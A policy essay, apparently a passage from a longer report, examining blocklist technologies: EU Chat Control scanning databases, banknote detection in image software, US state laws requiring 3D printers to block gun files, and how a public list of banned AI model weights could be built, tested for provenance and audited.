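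Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo currently scan under the exemption, according to Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. From 1 February 2027, companies that scan must publish figures on their matches, error rates and false positives, as the Swedish campaigner Alexandersson (2026) noted in *Chat Control 2*. If they report hash matches separately from classifier results, outsiders will get useful evidence about how well the existing lists work.

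In the permanent regulation, the Council wants to keep voluntary scanning, which can cover every user of a service. Parliament wants authorities to order scanning, but only of particular users, for known material, and with a judge's approval. EDRi's *Chat Control is in the final stretch* points out the odd result that Parliament, long seen as the defender of privacy, is the side that wants mandatory scanning.

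The choice would affect which databases companies use. At least nine governments want voluntary scanning to cover known CSAM, new CSAM and grooming, according to a German diplomatic cable described in anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). That would involve all three of the Centre's databases. Parliament's limit would confine scanning to the database of known CSAM, which the draft defines as material that national authorities have already identified. The limit would better protect users from unreliable classifiers, but it could also make the Centre the only lawful source of hashes for searching private messages. Companies might then have to stop using NCMEC's list for that purpose.

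The trilogue of 29 September did not resolve this. Negotiators agreed only on matters concerning the EU Centre and remained divided over private chats, as Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*. In June, the only open question about the Centre was whether it could search public content on its own initiative, as Parliament wanted. The Commission and the Council already planned to let it search at the request of a victim or a national authority, according to the Council of the EU (2026). With the wider power, the Centre would both keep the list and look for copies of the pictures on it, but national authorities would still have to identify new entries.

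Ireland, which has held the Council's presidency since July, had no mandate to accept Parliament's model for private messages, according to the presidency's account of the September meeting, as reported by Alexandersson. The presidency then considered bypassing Parliament's negotiators and approaching the leaders of Parliament's political groups, according to the German cable discussed in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). The presidency denied having contacted the group leaders.

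The current draft would not require anyone to scan content on people's devices. The Commission's 2022 proposal could have led to such scanning, but Parliament and later the Council rejected that part. According to the presidency's June note, encrypted services fall within the regulation's scope, so they could have other duties, such as assessing risks. But the regulation would not require them to decrypt messages or create access to them.

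That protection became less certain at the end of November. A leaked Irish proposal would remove the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that companies could then choose, though they would not be required, to scan messages on the device before encrypting them. Parliament had made protecting encrypted messages a condition for discussing detection at all. The day before the governments' ambassadors met to discuss the mandate, the former MEP Breyer (2026) reported in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists had signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning.

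The ambassadors met on 2 December, and the presidency hoped to finish negotiations at the trilogue on 8 December. If there is no deal, companies can keep scanning unencrypted messages under the interim regulation until April 2028.

The databases would not come into use soon after a deal. Parliament wants the rules on the Centre to apply nine months after the regulation enters into force, but the Council wants to wait 48 months for the databases while allowing voluntary scanning immediately. If the regulation entered into force in early 2027 on the Council's terms, companies would have a permanent right to scan about four years before the Centre had to offer them a list. Until then, they would have to use their existing lists.

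## Banknote detection in image software and gun-file detection in 3D printers

The EU Centre's databases would help companies find pictures that people store or send, whereas detectors for banknotes and gun files stop a general-purpose machine from doing what its owner asks. Some image-editing programs have blocked users from opening pictures of banknotes since about 2003, apparently without any law requiring it. In 2026, New York and California passed laws that could require 3D printers, which build solid objects from digital designs, to block attempts to make guns and certain gun parts.

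### How banknote detection reached Photoshop

In May 2000 the governors of the G10 central banks, which represent large industrial economies, authorised work on a system to deter counterfeiting on home computers. The Bank for International Settlements (2004) announced in March of that year that the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group had developed technology to stop computers from capturing or reproducing "a protected banknote". The group had 27 members, according to *27 Central Banks Push Anti-Counterfeit Software*, a news summary by the Slashdot user securitas.

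The central banks gave the banknote-detection code to manufacturers for free. It first appeared in Photoshop CS, Adobe's image editor, which blocked people from opening images of currency, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004). Ulead PhotoImpact and Jasc Paint Shop Pro also included the code.

Many users learned about the detector only in January 2004. They filled Adobe's message boards with complaints, and some feared the company would block copyrighted or adult images next, according to CRN's *Adobe Quietly Incorporated Government-Developed Anti-counterfeit Measures*. Adobe's Kevin Connor replied that this was "not a step down the road towards Adobe becoming Big Brother".

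The central banks' group had prepared for the publicity. In a memo of 9 January 2004, published by EFF, it told members to make sure their spokespeople knew its prepared answers. EFF also published an email in which the writer, apparently someone at Adobe, asked whether a draft statement for the user forum was acceptable before posting it. Adobe, which had put the detector into use, was therefore apparently seeking outside approval for its explanation to customers.

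### What outsiders worked out about the detector

Central banks decide which notes to protect, and they can design notes that machines can recognise. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, showed in 2002 that some colour photocopiers recognise a pattern of small circles on banknotes. He named it the EURion constellation, after the euro and Orion. *Software detection of banknote images* (Murdoch, 2006) explained that central banks later extended detection from photocopiers to image software and home inkjet printers.

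Steven Murdoch, also at Cambridge, tested the software and reported in *Software Detection of Currency* that Photoshop and Paint Shop Pro accepted and refused the same borderline pictures, which suggested that they used the same code. He also found Digimarc's ticker symbol in that code. Digimarc specialises in watermarking, which hides a machine-readable signal in an image. Later news reports confirmed that the company had written the detector for the central banks.

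In another test, Murdoch cut a picture of a $20 note into tiles and rearranged them. The new picture had the same colours in the same amounts, but the software no longer recognised it as money, so detection depended on more than the amount of each colour.

Adobe and Jasc said that including the banknote detector in their software was optional and that they did not receive its source code or details of its algorithm. The Federal Reserve would not say how many other companies used the detector, citing confidentiality agreements.

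The software also blocked some lawful work. American law allows one-sided colour pictures of banknotes if they are much smaller or larger than real notes, but the detector refused to open the file whatever size the user planned to print. Adobe asked customers to report unexpected glitches, but it could not correct the algorithm itself.

In 2004, the European Union was reportedly drafting a law to make banknote detection compulsory. No such law seems to have followed, and the central banks described adoption as voluntary.

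There is also no known case of anyone setting the detector to block anything but money. The code is secret, so this isn't proof, but it is fairly good evidence, because Photoshop's users open enormous numbers of pictures and see at once when one won't open. If Adobe or the central banks had added cartoon characters or protest posters, designers would probably have noticed within days. An addition would be much easier to hide in a scanner like Apple's, which would not have shown users its matches.

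### How a printer could recognise a gun part

When Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, promoted New York's law on 3D printers, he said that the printers would refuse to make guns much as commercial printers don't print US currency, according to ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026). "Ghost guns" are homemade guns that have no serial numbers and are hard for the police to trace.

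Police submitted about 27,500 recovered privately made guns to federal authorities in 2023, up from 1,600 in 2017, according to *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, Associated Press, 2026). The federal report behind these figures did not specify how many came from 3D printers.

Recognising a gun part is harder than recognising a banknote. A design file usually describes the surface of an object, and software called a slicer converts it into G-code, a long list of movements for the printer. Choosing slightly thinner layers changes most of those instructions, though the finished object is nearly the same. Checking for a forbidden file by its cryptographic hash would therefore miss almost every new print of it.

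The detector would instead have to compare shapes. It would measure each design's dimensions and other features, look for similar parts in a digital library and refuse the job if the resemblance was close enough. Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth, compared this to a phone app that identifies trees from photographs. Somebody must choose which parts go into the library and how close a resemblance counts as a match.

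### New York's library of forbidden designs

New York's governor signed the state's law on 27 May 2026 as part of the budget, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). It covers 3D printers and computer-controlled machines that cut an object out of a block. Sellers will have to equip both with "blocking technology" that prevents any job from starting until an algorithm has evaluated and cleared the file.

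The text, New York State Legislature's *S. 9005--C* (2026), sets out four steps:

1. Within 90 days, by about 25 August 2026, the Division of Criminal Justice Services and two other state bodies convene a working group of experts.
2. Within a year of convening, the group recommends minimum standards for the technology.
3. Within nine months of receiving the recommendations, the division issues rules.
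4. One year after the rules, it becomes illegal to sell or deliver a printer without blocking technology.

The sales ban will begin in late May 2029 if everyone takes all the time allowed. It will begin later, or never, if the group decides the technology is not feasible. There seems to have been no news of the group's first meeting.

The law also authorises the division to "create and maintain a library of firearms blueprint files", including scans of guns that the police have seized. The division can add files as it finds them, and may ask another agency or a university in New York to help. Printer manufacturers, software vendors and certain experts may use the library to develop detectors, but the division must forbid them to publish its contents, so the public would not be able to read it.

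The law has no procedure for someone whose printer wrongly refuses a job. The attorney general can sue a seller whose printers lack blocking technology, and so can anyone harmed by such a sale, but a printer that blocks too much does not violate the law. Manufacturers therefore have a legal reason to make their detectors strict. Only customer complaints restrain them, unless the working group recommends a limit on wrongful refusals and the division adopts it.

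### California waits for a private standard

California's law, AB 2047, changed repeatedly before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 26 September 2026 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence*, 2026). An early version would have had the state's Department of Justice certify detection algorithms. By June the bill instead required manufacturers to attest that their printers had blocking technology, and the department to publish a list of approved models (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2026). The bill also made it a crime to disable the technology in order to make guns (California Senate, *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)*).

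In August legislators removed the list of models, the penalties and the details of how the algorithm should work from the bill, according to Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026). The new version depends on ASTM International, a private organisation that writes technical standards and had none for gun detection at the time. Kerry Stevenson, who runs the 3D-printing news site Fabbaloo, speculated that senators wanted to vote for gun control and leave ASTM to stop an unworkable plan.

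Under the final text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), the Department of Justice must check every three months from July 2027 whether ASTM has published a standard, and whether the standard shows that blocking is feasible. If so, the department has two years to publish its own "minimum performance standards", and the sales ban starts a year after that. If ASTM has published nothing by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking. If ASTM publishes just before that date, the ban might not start until 2032.

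The department, rather than ASTM, would make the final decision on the standard. It may add requirements, adopt another state's standards and update its own later. It may also let manufacturers certify their own printers.

The law does not specify who would keep the list of forbidden designs. Its only mention of a library is in an exemption from civil liability for people who distribute gun files solely to develop or test blocking technology or to maintain "an updated library" for that purpose. A software company could therefore end up curating the list without any duty to publish it or explain its choices. The exemption might also protect an outside researcher who exchanged gun files to test a detector.

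| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the detection standard | Division of Criminal Justice Services, advised by a working group | Department of Justice, once ASTM has published a standard |
| Who keeps the forbidden designs | The division, if it creates a library | Not specified |
| Who can see them | Manufacturers, vendors and certain experts | Not specified |
| How the rules change | The division can add designs to its library | The department can update its performance standards |
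| What would prevent a sales ban | A finding that blocking is not feasible | No suitable ASTM standard |
| Procedure for a wrongful refusal | None | None |

### Washington's stricter bill

Washington State considered a tougher requirement with an earlier deadline. HB 2321 would have required blocking features on every 3D printer sold there from July 2027. The bill died on 12 March 2026, according to BillTrack50's *WA HB2321* (2026).

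Washington State Legislature's *HB 2321* would have required detection technology in 3D printers to reject gun files "with a high degree of reliability" and stop even "a user with significant technical skill" from getting around it. Phillip Torrone, managing director of the electronics company Adafruit, expected printers to compare every file with a government-maintained database (*Washington State May Mandate 'Firearm Blueprint Detection Algorithms' For 3D Printers*).

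Washington passed a separate bill, HB 2320, which the governor signed on 24 March. Everytown's *Washington Governor Signs Landmark Bill to Address Threat of 3D-Printed Ghost Guns* (2026) describes it as strengthening the state's existing ghost gun law. The requirement for printers was in the bill that failed, as Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls* (2026) had noted a week earlier.

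### Pipes, hooks and compulsory updates

Opponents' most basic objection is that an object's shape does not show what it is for. A gun barrel is a tube, and a replica can have the same outline as a weapon. Rory Mir of EFF told Lieb that harmless pipes might look like gun parts, and that a detector might mistake an S-shaped wall hanger for an auto sear, a part that converts a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. New York's definition makes detection harder because it includes parts "designed and intended" for such a conversion, and a printer cannot determine intent.

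Even a low error rate could affect many people. Lieb reports that there are more than three million 3D printers in the world. If 300,000 of them each ran one job a day and their detectors wrongly blocked one job in a thousand, they would stop 300 people a day from printing something lawful.

Julian Chultarsky, of the shape-matching company Physna, told Lieb that "Geometric search is mature" and ready for this use. Physna sells such technology, so it has an interest in saying so. The claim may well be right about finding close copies of known parts, which engineers already do with catalogues of components. It doesn't show how often a detector would refuse ordinary objects, or how well it would work against people trying to deceive it.

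EFF argued in April 2026 that users need very little skill to alter a gun design enough to escape detection, and that once somebody had published an altered design, anyone could print it. Bill Decker, executive chairman of the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that criminals would change their designs or print elsewhere. His association supports the New York and California measures, but he said the technology is "not going to work".

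EFF also objected that manufacturers would have to keep updating both the algorithm and the database. Neither state's law explicitly requires owners to install updates. But a printer with a fixed list would detect fewer current designs every year, so regulators would have good reason to demand updates. Each update could then change which designs a printer blocks, years after its owner bought it.

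The laws don't specify whether the detector should run on the printer or on a company's server. Stevenson expects printers to need an internet connection and to send every design to an outside service, which would expose inventors' unpublished work. Checking designs on the printer would protect privacy better, but it would give a copy of the detector to people who want to defeat it.

Makers of open-source equipment have a further problem, because owners who can modify a printer's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, can remove the detector. Many hobbyists replace their printer's firmware with versions that anyone can modify. One earlier version of California's bill described printers that would accept instructions only from a single program, possibly the manufacturer's own. This would have made the block harder to remove, but it would also have shut out independent slicers. Adafruit,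 which makes open-source hardware, warned that the New York and Washington proposals could damage education and innovation, according to 3D Printing Industry.

California's final law no longer includes the single-program design or the crime of disabling a detector. New York's law restricts sellers but not what owners later do to their printers. New York's working group must still recommend safeguards against circumvention, and strong safeguards could lock out open-source firmware even if the law contains no reference to it.

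### The supporters' replies

Gun-file detection could satisfy its supporters without stopping every gun. In *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, a post for the Syracuse Law Review, Barros Farrar explains that they are betting that most people who would have made a gun will give up if an ordinary printer blocks the job. This is plausible for a teenager who has just watched a video about printing guns, but less so for a trafficker who can buy an older printer or find an altered design.

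Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the California bill, argued that it stops printed guns "at the source, before they can harm our communities", according to *Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates* (2026). Laws against possessing an untraceable gun usually apply only after somebody has made one. Samuel Levy of Everytown, the gun-safety group that sponsored the bill, told Lieb that 3D printing was "the new frontier of the fight against ghost guns".

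Both laws also delay any sales ban until experts have considered whether the technology works. This reasonably answers critics who call it impossible, since nobody has to install a detector that doesn't exist. But feasibility is a matter of degree. A working group could call a detector feasible because it catches most known gun files, while people who print plumbing parts might judge it by how often it wrongly blocks a pipe.

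California's law applies to future sales of printers, including second-hand sales, and EFF had warned that owners would be unable to resell older printers that could not comply. The final text has no general exemption for industrial machines. It exempts only printers used exclusively to make props for the entertainment industry, though the Department of Justice may add other exceptions. Moms Demand Action, which campaigns with Everytown, however, described the law as focused on future sales of consumer printers, with little disruption to legitimate uses.

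### Why money is easier to protect than gun laws

Central banks print the notes their detector is meant to recognise, so they know exactly which notes exist and can put a signal into every one, as an AI company might mark its own model weights. The designers of printed guns have no reason to mark their files and good reason to disguise them. A counterfeit note also has to look like the original, so changes that fool the detector may spoil the forgery. A gun part only has to fit and function, so its designer can change much of its appearance.

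The category of banknotes is also stable and largely undisputed. It grows when a central bank issues a new note, and hardly anyone claims a right to print money. But gun designers can publish a new part at any time, and Americans disagree about whether people should be allowed to make such parts. Eleven states generally prohibit 3D-printed guns and six more require serial numbers, according to Everytown's count in Lieb's article. The National Rifle Association regards homemade guns as an American tradition and says these measures restrict only people who obey the law.

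Critics fear that a detector for guns would make it easier to block other objects. Barros Farrar mentions protest symbols, repair parts, fan art and whistles that people printed for demonstrations against immigration raids. There are no current plans to block any of these, and New York's law limits the library to firearms and illegal firearm parts, so openly adding whistles would require a new law. A manufacturer could still choose to block such objects, since it would already have the detector, and companies that sell expensive spare parts might ask it to.

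Owners would at least see the printer refuse a design, and could publish it and ask other people to try it, as Citizen Lab did with phrases on Apple's engraving website. Researchers can also study gun files more freely than child-abuse images. New York punishes possession of the files only when someone intends to make guns illegally or to pass the files to certain people, including anyone in the state without both a gunsmith's licence and a federal firearms licence. An outside auditor could keep gun files to test a detector, but might break the law by planning to share them with an unlicensed colleague in New York. However, a curator could defend a doubtful entry by saying that the object resembled a gun part, whereas nobody could defend adding a protest poster to a banknote detector by saying that it resembled a banknote.

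Legislators debated the printer laws in public, while the central banks arranged their system through private agreements and left users to discover it. Printer blocking may also spread through private agreements. Fabbaloo's *US Prosecutors Call on Bambu Lab, Creality, and Flashforge* reported that a group of American prosecutors has urged these three large manufacturers to put blocking technology consistent with New York's law into every printer they sell in the United States. If the companies agreed, people in states that allow home-printed guns would get printers that block them, even though their own legislatures had not voted for it.

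## A list of banned AI model weights

New York and California may soon require 3D printers to block certain designs, but no law in force appears to require phones or computers to block certain AI models, and no bill that would do so has come to light. But governments have found other ways to ban or withdraw particular models, and much of the technology for a device ban already exists. A scanner could compare the files on a laptop with a list of banned model weights, much as Apple planned to compare photos with a list of abuse images.

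A list of banned weights would matter most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can switch a model off. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the company loses this control once it publishes the weights.

### Bans that stop short of people's own devices

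Several governments have banned specific AI products from their own equipment. In early 2025, Texas and Australia barred DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, from government devices. Those orders mainly concerned the app and the website, which an administrator can find and remove. DeepSeek's weights are harder to find because another company can build them into its own product. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report with the House's committee on China that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

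The *No Adversarial AI Act*, a bill that two senators introduced in the U.S. Congress in June 2025, is the nearest thing to a blocklist of models. A federal purchasing council would list all AI developed by a "foreign adversary" such as China. The White House budget office would publish the list, and the council would update it at least every 180 days. Federal agencies would have to consider removing the listed systems, with exceptions for research, testing, counter-terrorism and critical work. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, records the House version as under deliberation.

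A model's owner could have it removed from the list by certifying that no foreign adversary had produced it, if the council agreed. Proof that the model was harmless would make no difference, because the bill bans models for their origin. The bill's definitions also don't make clear whether an American company's adapted version of a Chinese model belongs on the list.

US officials have looked for other ways to discourage companies from using Chinese models. ChinaTechNews's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarised an Axios report that they had considered procurement restrictions, security warnings and adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, a public list of foreign organisations that face US trade restrictions. Adding them might achieve little, since the Chinese developer Zhipu is already on the list and anyone can still download the weights of its newest open model. *Washington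 Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that the US had not imposed a blanket ban as of mid-October 2026.

Websites that host models sometimes remove one. In June 2022 Hugging Face, the best-known of these sites, disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from a message board notorious for racist abuse. People debated the decision publicly, and copies that had already been downloaded kept working.

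In June 2026 negotiators agreed on an EU law against producing and distributing tools used to generate CSAM, according to EPP Group's *Deal reached* (2026). Britain has passed the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. As introduced in 2025, the bill made it a crime to make, possess or supply an image generator designed to produce CSAM. Neither measure depends on a list. Prosecutors must prove their case about a particular tool, and the defendant can contest it.

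The American government acted much faster in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered Anthropic employees who were not citizens.

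The government was apparently concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards on certain cybersecurity tasks. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in statute (Defensemirror, *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5*, 2026). By 1 July the government had relaxed the controls and Fable 5 was available worldwide again (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

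The order took effect within hours because both models ran on Anthropic's servers. A House bill would give the Department of Homeland Security a standing power to order leading AI companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Like the order, that power would apply to companies, so to stop people from running a model they had already downloaded, a government would need a way to block it on their devices.

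### One model and ten descendants

Suppose a government wants to ban Heron, an imaginary open-weight language model that is unusually good at writing malware. Heron's weights consist of seven billion numbers, called parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 112 billion bits, or 14 GB.

The simplest entry is a cryptographic hash of Heron's file. It takes 32 bytes but matches only exact copies, and people usually modify open models. They fine-tune a model, training it further for a particular job. They quantise it, storing each number with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. They also merge it with other models by averaging the weights.

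An entry could instead cover any model similar enough to Heron. A program would compare each model with Heron and score its similarity from 0 to 1, and the device would block every model that scored above a threshold. The scores in this table are invented.

| File | Score | Exact hash | Threshold of 0.90 | Threshold of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron, 14 GB | 1.00 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
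| 1. Renamed copy, 14 GB | 1.00 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 2. 8-bit version, 7 GB | 0.99 | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| 3. 4-bit version, 3.5 GB | 0.99 | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| 4. Customer-service version | 0.98 | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| 5. Medical version | 0.97 | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| 6. Version trained to refuse hacking requests | 0.97 | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
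| 7. Merge with another model | 0.93 | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| 8. Version trained at length on Korean text | 0.84 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 9. Version with some layers removed | 0.60 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 10. New small model trained on Heron's answers | 0.04 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Unrelated model of the same design | 0.55 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

The hash blocks two of the eleven Heron files. The government could add hashes for the other nine, but it would have to find each file first, and people would keep making new files. A threshold of 0.90 blocks eight of the eleven with a single entry. A threshold of 0.50 blocks ten, but it also blocks an unrelated model.

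Similarity is a poor guide to danger. Version 6 no longer helps with hacking, but its weights are still almost the same as Heron's, so a device using either threshold would refuse it. A hospital that relied on the medical version could suddenly lose it because of a decision about malware.

The reverse mistake could affect far more people. If somebody trained a harmless model to write malware and the government listed only that version, a similarity rule would probably also block the harmless original and every other model derived from it. An entry based on similarity therefore needs a list of exceptions, or a test for what the dangerous version added.

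### Tests of whether one model descends from another

Researchers call this kind of comparison provenance testing. They developed it mainly to settle disputes about copying, and some tests now work well on ordinary derivatives.

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) tested whether one model descends from another by comparing their behaviour. They gave the suspect model and its possible parent the same random prompts and counted how often both produced the same next token (a word or part of a word). They then compared that rate with how often the suspect agreed with unrelated "control" models. If a suspect agrees with Heron on 50% of prompts and with no control model on more than 30%, it probably descends from Heron.

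On two benchmarks with more than 600 models in total, this test found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of its positive verdicts were correct. On the larger benchmark, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised the share of derived models found from 56% to 77% but lowered the accuracy of its positive verdicts from 95% to 92%.

Suppose a suspect model agrees with Heron on 31% of prompts and with the closest control model on 30%. Over 3,000 prompts, that is 930 matches against 900, a difference that could easily be chance. Over 30,000 prompts, it is 9,300 against 9,000, which probably isn't chance. The larger test detects a real resemblance, but two models can resemble each other slightly because their developers used similar training data.

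*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) also tests behaviour, but with specially constructed prompts. Its test identified between 87.5% and 97.8% of the fine-tuned and quantised versions of two models with seven and eight billion parameters, and 64 of 70 merged models.

Other tests compare the weights directly. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025), which used a test set of 55 pairs of models, computes a score from mathematical properties of the weights and counts two models as related if the score passes a threshold. *SELF* (2025) measures the distance between models, with a lower number meaning a closer relationship. All six fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2 came within its limit of 13, while an older method missed some of them.

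*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which two independent developers released in July 2026, may be the most practical of these tools. It samples fixed positions in a model's weights, so it needs to read only 100–300 MB of a 7-billion-parameter model. It combines four kinds of comparison into a probability that two models are related. At 0.90 or above it reports a relationship, and between 0.50 and 0.90 it labels the evidence suggestive but inconclusive. The developers chose cautious settings because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed relationship.

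| Test | Derivatives found | False matches |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | 80–90% | 5–10% of positive verdicts |
| *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* | 87.5–97.8% | 0–0.6% of unrelated models |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | 13 of 13 | 0 of 107 comparisons |

The false-match figures are not directly comparable. Suppose a laptop maker tests 1,000 models, of which ten descend from Heron. A test that identifies nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.6% of the other 990 will flag about 15 models, about six of them wrongly. A low false-match rate can therefore mean that 40% of the blocked models do not descend from Heron.

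Zero errors in 107 comparisons is a good result, but it would be compatible with a true error rate of nearly 3% even if the comparisons were independent. They were not, since they involved only 15 models. Hugging Face hosts about 2.9 million repositories, so a 3% error rate would mean some 87,000 wrong matches to each listed model. The true rate is probably much lower, but nobody has tested these tools at close to that scale. The developers also fitted their probabilities to artificially generated models, so a score of 0.90 may not mean a 90% chance that one model descends from the other.

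In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between part of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and part of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. People argued about the figure for days until somebody compared it with the scores for unrelated models, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could repeat the calculation. To have a fair chance of contesting an entry on the list, a model's owner would need the score, the scores for unrelated models and the software that produced them.

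The tenth descendant, the new model trained on Heron's answers, inherits none of Heron's weights, so no test of weights can identify it. A test of behaviour might, but the device would have to run a suspect model on hundreds or thousands of prompts before allowing or blocking its use.

### Routes to a longer ban

A curator could widen the ban on Heron in several ways without announcing it. Each has a check that would at least partly reveal it.

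| Change | Check | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A new entry in a routine update | A public, dated log of every version, with signed entries | On a secret list, which model the entry covers |
| A lower threshold, with the same entries | Published settings, and a fixed set of models that outsiders test after each update | Effects on models outside the set |
| A wider legal category | A legal ground for every entry, and regular totals for each ground | A broader reading of the same words |
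| A special list for selected devices | Root hashes that devices and independent witnesses compare | A device that displays one root hash and uses another list |

New entries are the easiest to detect. The signatures and consistency proofs that cryptographers have designed for secret lists would also work for a list of models, and if the list were public, anyone could compare this week's version with last week's.

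Lowering the threshold is harder to notice because, as with perceptual hashes, it leaves the root hash unchanged. In the Heron example, lowering it from 0.90 to 0.50 blocks three more models, one of them unrelated. The publisher should therefore include the threshold and the test software in the data it hashes.

The settings also include the choice of control models. When Nikolić and colleagues used four randomly chosen control models instead of all 57 on their larger benchmark, more than 90% of the positive verdicts were wrong. A curator could sharply increase the number of blocked models just by changing the control models, and might not realise it.

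Outsiders could check the settings by keeping a set of, say, 500 lawful models, trying to run them all after each update, and noting which ones a device refuses. This would work only if the device showed the result, as Apple's engraving filter did when Citizen Lab tested it.

Legislators usually widen a legal category in public. In October 2026 the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on new British offences that cover "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate images. If British devices already had a list of models made for CSAM, adding these tools to it would be technically easy. Readers of the legislation would know that the category had grown, but not which models the curator had put in it.

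Officials can also use an old power in a new way. The June order against Anthropic relied on existing export-control authority, and Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known American use of its kind. If officials had to publish a legal ground for each entry, people could at least see when a power was being used in a new way and challenge it.

Comparing root hashes would reveal whether one group of devices had been given a special list. As in Apple's plan, though, a compromised laptop could display the correct hash while using a different list, and only someone who examined that laptop would have a chance of finding out.

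### Changes that no check would catch

Some abuses would not show up in the records. A curator might list Heron because a competitor complained, but cite its ability to write malware, summarize the tests accurately and sign the entry. If another model wrote malware just as well and stayed off the list, comparing the two might raise suspicion but could not prove a motive.

Outsiders would also struggle to notice what the curator left out. The curator might never list a dangerous model whose developer had friends in government, and there would be no entry to inspect or appeal against. Independent researchers could test popular models and publish those they thought the curator had missed, but they wouldn't find the obscure ones.

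The list could also affect models that are not on it. If developers did not know what might get a model listed, some would avoid publishing borderline models, and nobody could count the ones they withheld.

### What an open list could contain

The usual reasons for keeping a blocklist secret are much weaker for most AI models than for abuse images, because most open-weight models are legal to download and study. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses, from start-ups to large companies, are increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models. Any of these businesses could check an entry on the list without special permission.

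Researchers have recovered thumbnails from PhotoDNA hashes, but a hash of model weights contains no such image, so publishing it would not expose a victim. Keeping the list secret would not stop people from learning that a model was on it if their devices refused to run that model. Publishing the exact similarity test is riskier because it could help someone evade it. A curator might reasonably publish the entries and the threshold but let qualified outsiders examine part of the test in private.

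A public entry for Heron could look like this:

- **Model:** Heron, seven billion parameters, with the developer's name
- **Files:** the SHA-256 hash of every listed file
- **Derivatives:** similarity of 0.90 or more, with the version of the test and a list of exceptions
- **Reason:** the legal ground and a summary of the evidence
- **Listed by:** the official or organisation responsible
- **Dates:** listed 1 March 2027, expires 1 September 2027 unless renewed
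- **Appeal:** where to apply, who decides and how long it takes

American bills already contain some of these elements. The No Adversarial AI Act would make its list public. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions Act of 2024* (2024), an earlier proposal to restrict federal purchases, would also have required a public notice whenever a year passed without an update. The notice would let people distinguish a list that officials had reviewed and left unchanged from one they had forgotten.

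Anyone whose model the entry blocks should be able to appeal. The No Adversarial AI Act would let only the owner of the listed AI ask for its removal. The hospital with the medical version of Heron would need its own right to argue that its version was safe. It could do so without confessing to a crime, unlike someone who contests an entry on a CSAM list.

Expiry would help because a model may not stay exceptional for long. The House Homeland Security Committee reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build cyber exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's American developer had considered it too dangerous for general release. If 20 unlisted models could soon do what Heron does, the ban on Heron would mostly inconvenience its lawful users. An expiry date would make the curator review the ban. Renewal could become automatic, though, so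 each renewal should require new evidence.

The main drawback of making the list public is that it draws attention to the banned models. People who had never heard of Heron would learn that the government considered it especially good at writing malware. This hardly matters for a model that millions of people already use, but it is a serious objection for an obscure one. The curator could leave out download links, as a newspaper might, but people can often find a file by its name alone.

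### Models made to produce abuse images

The case for openness is weakest for models made to generate CSAM. Where possessing such a model is a crime, an independent researcher cannot download it to check an entry. Testing the model could also create new illegal images. A published list of names would give offenders a directory, which is one reason pages that published the Finnish and Danish lists were blocked.

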